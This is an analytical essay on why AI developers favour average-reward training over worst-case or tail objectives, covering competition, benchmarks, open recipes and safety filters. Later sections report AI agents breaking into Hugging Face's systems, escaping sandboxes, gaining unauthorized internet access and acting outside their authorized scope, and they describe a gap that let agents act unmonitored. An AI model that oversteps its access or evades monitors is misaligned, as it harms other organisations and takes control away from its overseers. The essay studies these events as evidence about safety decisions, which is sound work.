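| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it does |
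| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still includes an appendix of Anthropic's commitments related to competitors.

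The commitment for a company in the lead closely resembles the race model, in which the size of the lead determines how cautious the leader can be. It is strong evidence that competition affects how much caution a developer will commit to on its own. But the policy covers pausing and catastrophic risks, not training objectives. A developer could adopt a mild tail objective without pausing anything, so the policy supports the competition argument only by analogy.

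### Whether customers pay for reliability

Companies that sell models to businesses may have a reason to care about more than the average. A bank that uses an agent to approve refunds has to deal with every wrong refund, and it can test models on its own tasks instead of relying on public scores. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms test agents repeatedly, set minimum results for each measure in advance and avoid combining the measures into one score. A high success rate would then not make up for frequent rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it lets an agent act without supervision. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

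These recommendations and stated worries show potential demand, but it is hard to find evidence that business customers choose, or pay more for, a less capable model because it is more reliable.

What customers want also depends on how they use the model. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate random failures by trying again. If a check catches every failure, Agent B completes 99% of tasks within two attempts, while Agent A stays at 90%. Trying again does not help once the agent has paid out a refund, and it is more useful to know in advance which tasks the agent will fail. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed records, so a business would often not notice the failure in time.

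Customer demand therefore mainly encourages developers to make models predictable and reduce common errors. It gives them less reason to prevent failures that are so rare that a customer would probably never see one, or that mostly hurt other people.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Benchmark designers could reduce the pressure to guess by adding penalties for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty in each question. They argue that adding a few specialized tests would have little effect while the main leaderboards still penalized uncertainty. They repeated their case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

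Some new evaluations do reward caution. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, and takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when a system is more than 80% confident. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it measures how they behave as sold. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models how confident they are and uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% gets an average score of 0.21, while one that states 100% gets 0.7. The benchmark has only 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of the models scored better than the human tester.

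Scoring rules alone may not be enough to make models abstain when they should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models about penalties of different sizes for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed about the same and remained a useful guide to which answers were right, but they did not use this information to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. This suggests that developers would have to train for abstention as well as test for it. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It argues that a language model cannot detect that its answer lacks a factual basis, so better benchmarks can only teach it to abstain in contexts that resemble its training examples. The finding that stated confidence is informative is evidence against the strong form of this claim, at least for questions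 like those in the 2026 test.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), researchers trained a model on programming tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. In principle, the model should abstain only when its chance of success is below 10%, but it learned to abstain on 97.5% of the validation tasks and on all 400 tasks of LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. Its rate of false claims fell to 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of the validation tasks.

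*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed level of caution by putting the confidence target in the prompt and training the model to answer or abstain accordingly. According to the paper, an earlier attempt failed to make the model behave differently for different targets. Such methods still maximize an average, but they would let one model do well on both kinds of benchmark by guessing unless wrong answers are penalized.

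### Scoring by the average and training on it

Even when a benchmark reports an average, developers can train on any objective that makes the model score well. Many already depart from the plain average when it helps. GLM-5's reasoning stage, for instance, gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Adaptive reweighting by Panaganti and colleagues raised overall success on mathematics problems, and in one experiment by Chaudhary and colleagues, a more risk-averse objective raised average reward. If such results held at scale, competition for benchmark scores would encourage developers to use tail objectives.

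Benchmarks may have more influence on which model a developer releases. In the three-group example, one model has the higher average and the other has a much better worst group. A developer who trained both and chose by average score would release the first, however they were trained. Researchers who repeatedly see this happen will probably stop trying methods that produce the second kind of model, even if nobody decides against those methods.

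The incentive argument therefore depends on how much tail objectives reduce a model's capability. If the reduction is substantial, published scores and fast-moving rivals give a developer strong reasons to avoid these objectives. If it is close to zero, competition explains why developers might not bother to try them, but not why they would reject them.

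## Would developers choose differently without competitors or with better algorithms?

If tail objectives are rare mainly because of published scores and fast-moving rivals, developers with no product to sell should use them more often than companies do. If the reason is technical, both groups should use them about equally rarely, and companies should adopt them once someone finds a stable way to train on them with little extra compute. The published recipes also fit two other explanations. Developers may copy objectives from one another and from shared software without reconsidering them, or they may judge that filters, monitoring and release tests handle rare failures better than the training objective can.

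| If the main cause is | Non-commercial developers would | After a cheap robust method appears, companies would | After a serious failure, companies would |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | use tail objectives more often | adopt it only if it raises published scores | spend as little as outside pressure allows |
| Technical limits | do as companies do | adopt it fairly quickly | rely on other safeguards for now |
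| Habit and shared software | do as companies do | adopt it once popular recipes include it | keep the objective and add safeguards around it |
| Confidence in other safeguards | do as companies do | mostly ignore it | spend more on filters, monitoring and tests |

Comparing companies with non-commercial developers can separate competition from the other three causes, but it cannot separate those three from one another.

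### Developers with nothing to sell

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases its Olmo models together with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) defines the core goal of its reinforcement learning as maximizing the expected reward of a response. Ai2 used GRPO without a KL penalty, which the paper describes as common practice. The paper reports that removing the penalty allows larger changes to the policy and did not cause overoptimization or instability. Unlike GLM-5's reasoning stage, Ai2's training does not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so on this point the non-profit's objective is closer to a plain average than the company's.

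Ai2's other recipes are similar. Tülu 3, from 2024, combined DPO with reinforcement learning on automatic checks. TMax, which Ivison and colleagues developed at Ai2 and the University of Washington, also dropped the KL penalty.

The choice of prompts takes these recipes further from worst-case training. Ai2's developers reduced the share of certain kinds of maths problem because the model did especially badly on them. TMax's training program discards any task on which all 32 attempts get the same reward. The 9-billion-parameter model fails every attempt on roughly 40% of the tasks it tries, so the tasks it does worst on have no effect on the update. The program discards these tasks because, under GRPO, a prompt on which every response fails gives no signal. Even a task that the model solves once in 100 attempts has a 72% chance of producing 32 failures in a row, so an objective that put all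 its weight on the worst task would often give no signal.

Apertus is a stronger test because its developers have repeatedly accepted disadvantages for the sake of principle. ETH Zürich and EPFL lead the project with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes broad coverage of languages and cultures as a founding goal. The developers train only on openly available data, exclude restrictively licensed material and apply website owners' opt-outs to pages that crawlers had already collected. They pursue coverage through the data rather than through group DRO with languages as the groups, which would be a natural fit for their priorities. For example, reasoning problems in 12 languages make up about 14% of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

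The rest of the recipe resembles what companies use. Reinforcement learning on automatic checks comes first, followed by DPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 in its main stage. In that stage the 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 responses to each prompt, a judge model scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst become a training pair. The developers call this "MaxMin selection", but it is unrelated to max-min training. For an earlier DPO stage, used only on the 70-billion-parameter model, they averaged four scores for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. A response with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 therefore beats one with 4, 4, 4 and 3, although its lowest score is much worse. The four scores are highly correlated, so such cases are probably uncommon. The first version of Apertus used a different method, QRPO, also with a KL penalty. According to *Apertus* (2025),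 QRPO matched DPO on the smaller model and beat it on the larger one.

The last stage of Apertus 1.5 trains the model on values directly. A judge model reads each response alongside the Apertus charter, a published list of principles, and writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. Training then moves the model towards the answer it would give if it had seen that feedback. The developers kept this stage short to protect the model's earlier abilities. It still seemed to damage the 70-billion-parameter model's abilities, especially in mathematics, so they released that model without it. Apertus's developers had no customers to lose, yet they chose capability over an extra safeguard, as TMax's developers did with the KL penalty.

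These recipes are evidence against the simplest form of the competition argument, that companies would use tail objectives if they did not have to sell models. But concern about lost capability clearly exists outside companies too.

### Why the comparison is weak

The sample is very small. Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and TMax share software and several authors, including Lambert, so the four recipes effectively come from about two independent developers.

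Non-commercial developers measure success as companies do. Xu and colleagues report that DPO raised the overall average of their benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. Ivison and colleagues pick the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that scores highest on a terminal benchmark. Ai2's developers compare Olmo with Alibaba's Qwen models and describe Olmo as the best fully open reasoning model of its size. A high average score helps academic groups attract the attention, funding and recruits they need, so they may feel most of the pressure from benchmarks even without commercial competition.

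They also have less money for experiments. Ai2's developers write that their reinforcement-learning runs were too long and expensive to test the full range of objectives and datasets. To save time and computation, they reused the data mixture from their 7-billion-parameter model for the 32-billion-parameter one. They stopped training an improved version, Olmo 3.1, while its scores were still rising. A group with limited money has good reason to copy a recipe that already works, so even if it never tries a tail objective, we can't infer much about what it would do with a company's budget.

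A fairer test would need a developer with a large budget, no products and no interest in leaderboards. None appears to exist.

### What OpenAI paid for after its agents escaped

Events in 2026 provide a different test, of whether companies will accept delays and expense to prevent rare failures once those failures are visible. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and held back its largest planned run for longer. It acknowledged that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying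 it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and its headline contrasts this slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), 11 days after the pause began (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Together, the pauses stopped much of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning for about 25 days.

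OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of the model, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

A company that cared only about staying ahead would not have accepted these delays, so the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company can be cautious, is wrong. But all three decisions came after something had gone wrong, and the first incident had harmed another company. The decisions show that OpenAI will accept substantial delays to deal with failures that it or others have already noticed, but they are weak evidence of what it would do about failures nobody has seen, which a tail objective would have to prevent.

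None of the three decisions is known to have changed a training objective. OpenAI described stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, software patches and more monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company also said it was expanding its work against reward hacking, deception and unauthorized actions. That work might include new rewards or heavier penalties for bad behaviour, but OpenAI gave no details and does not publish its training objective. In coverage of the October restart, the changes it described were again to containment and monitoring.

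### How quickly cheap methods spread

Developers change their training methods quickly when a new one saves money or raises scores. Researchers at Stanford introduced DPO, which needs no reward model, in May 2023, and Meta was using it for Llama 3 within a year. DeepSeek published GRPO, which needs no critic, in February 2024. Other developers adopted it within months after DeepSeek-R1 made it widely known in January 2025.

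Removing the KL penalty from GRPO is a closer comparison, because it changes the objective itself:

| Date | Source | Reason for removing the KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from the electronics company Xiaomi | Lets the policy reach its full potential without making training less stable; follows two earlier projects |
| December 2025 | *Olmo 3* | "Common practice"; allows larger updates |
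| May 2026 | *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains | Large open training projects have "converged on omitting this term" |

The Xiaomi developers still felt they had to justify one change by its results, but a year later it had become a convention. So developers are willing to alter the objective, and they learn quickly about changes that work.

No large developer appears to have adopted a published worst-case method in the same way, although group DRO dates from 2019 and several versions for language models date from 2024. Ignorance cannot explain this, because researchers at Google tested ensembles of reward models and used group DRO to choose pretraining data, and the ByteDance researchers behind AdvPO had a substitute for ensembles that needs less compute. Neither company has said that its flagship models use these methods.

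The technical explanation fits most of this record, since DPO and GRPO each removed a network from training, while an ensemble adds several. The incentive explanation fits it just as well, because DPO, GRPO and removing the KL penalty also raised average scores, which worst-case methods do only sometimes.

The sampling rule that Zang and colleagues published in October 2026 could help show whether competition or a lack of better algorithms matters more. It requires almost no extra computation, but it raised average accuracy in only three of the six comparisons in which it improved results on the worst source. If companies adopt the rule within a year or so, as they did with DPO, then the computation and complexity that earlier methods required were probably the main obstacles. If they ignore it, either they doubt that it works on much larger models or they do not value the worst source enough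 to risk a lower average.

### Copied recipes and shared software

Much of the field trains with the same few libraries. Olmo 3 and TMax use Ai2's open-instruct, and Apertus 1.5 uses a modified copy of verl, which ByteDance started. A library makes some choices easier than others, so its defaults could keep an objective in use long after the original reasons for it have stopped applying.

The KL penalty shows how software libraries can influence developers' choices. The first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models used a controller that raised or lowered β, the penalty's weight, by up to 2% per update to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used library, included this controller until a rewrite deleted it. Developers who want it now have to write it themselves. They can still change a library's defaults, though. According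 to Lambert, open-instruct sets β to 0.05, but TMax's developers, who used that library, changed it to zero.

Changing one number is easy, while a tail objective usually needs new code, though sometimes only a little. Zang and colleagues designed their rule to fit the usual structure of training libraries, in which a sampler picks the data and an optimizer updates the model. The rule changes only which source supplies the next batch. A basic CVaR objective needs little more than a step that ranks the responses in a batch and drops the better ones. Software is therefore a small obstacle for any team that writes its own training code.

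Imitation probably matters more. The Olmo 3, MiMo and Mellum2 papers all cite other projects when explaining the decision to drop the KL penalty, and this is about as close as any developer comes to giving convention as a reason for an objective. Copying can be sensible. Ai2's first 7-billion-parameter reasoning run took about 15 days, and a team that can do only a few such runs will not want to use one on an objective that nobody has tested at that size. But if every team waits for another to go first, the objective stays untested whatever its merits. This could happen without commercial competition, and it would last until some large developer published a good result.

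### Filters and monitors in place of a new objective

OpenAI's response in 2026 suggests a more deliberate reason to leave the objective alone. Its new monitoring system runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every generated token. When a classifier flags something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It covers training, evaluations and internal use, but the filters that screen answers to customers work in a similar way.

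A filter that works well makes a tail objective less valuable. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 risky requests, a filter catches 95% of these answers, and a tail objective would halve the number of harmful answers that the model writes. The harmful answers that reach users per 100,000 risky requests are then:

| | No filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on average reward | 100 | 5 |
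| Trained on a tail objective | 50 | 2.5 |

The tail objective prevents 50 harmful answers without the filter but only 2.5 with it, and it causes the same loss of capability and the same trouble in training either way. This assumes that the filter catches the same share of the remaining failures. If the objective mainly removed blatant failures, which the filter would have stopped, it would help even less. A developer can also update a filter in days, apply it to several models and adjust how strict it is, whereas changing the objective means training again.

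Monitoring is not clearly cheaper than training on a tail objective. Monitoring adds 20% to costs for as long as the model runs, while a tail objective adds a cost once per training run. A company that pays for monitoring could afford a good deal of tail training, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI chose monitoring.

Monitors can also fail, and capable models may get better at evading them. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments, the agents found ways to escape from their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, although OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do so while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside research organizations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI has told them that it has patched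 all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. If an agent is looking for gaps in its monitor, its unmonitored behavior matters more than the table implies.

Filters can block a dangerous answer, but they cannot supply a good answer to a user whose language the model handles badly. Their availability may well explain why developers do not use CVaR to reduce harmful outputs, but it does not explain why they do not use group DRO to improve the model's weakest subjects or languages.

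### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a published trial in which a developer trained two copies of a frontier model with the same data and computation, one on average reward and one on a tail objective, and reported what each gained and lost. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 with reasonable confidence would take about 47,000 test responses from each model. If the tail objective had only small drawbacks and companies still ignored it, technical limits could no longer explain why it is rare.

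Public institutions could run a smaller version. The DPO run on the larger Apertus model took less than 12 hours on 144 computing nodes, so repeating it with a rule that favours the weakest data source would take at most about 1,700 node-hours. That model has 70 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than frontier models but about eight times the size of the largest models in the published group-robust trials.

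Companies could also disclose the objectives they tried and abandoned. Ai2's developers already do a little of this, reporting that discarding overlong responses gave no consistent improvement and that rewards for solving puzzles or controlling response length did not help either. They mention no tail objective among their failed experiments, which weakly suggests that they never tried one. Outsiders cannot infer even this much about closed laboratories.

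The Apertus charter stage shows that an abandoned experiment can mislead. After the release, Xu and colleagues found that the damage to the larger model came from a mismatch between the text-processing settings of two training stages. Once the settings were corrected, training was stable, charter alignment rose by 2.4%, performance in conversation fell by 1.2%, and most other abilities were unchanged. If a company had tried CVaR once, hit a similar bug and concluded that tail objectives damage models, nobody outside would know, and perhaps nobody inside would have looked again.

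If a prominent leaderboard ranked models by their weakest area instead of their average, developers' incentives would change even with the same algorithms. Such a leaderboard would need far more questions than current benchmarks have. With 20 areas of 100 questions each, a model whose true score is 80% in every area would typically get about 72% in its lowest area by chance. Reducing that error to one point would take roughly 5,600 questions per area. The organizers would also have to keep some areas secret, or developers would add training data for the listed ones and keep maximizing the average.

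If developers began to report group-robust training soon after a leaderboard that ranked models by their weakest areas became popular, the obstacle had been how the field evaluates models. If they tried it and their models' weakest areas did not improve, the technical objections to it would look much stronger.
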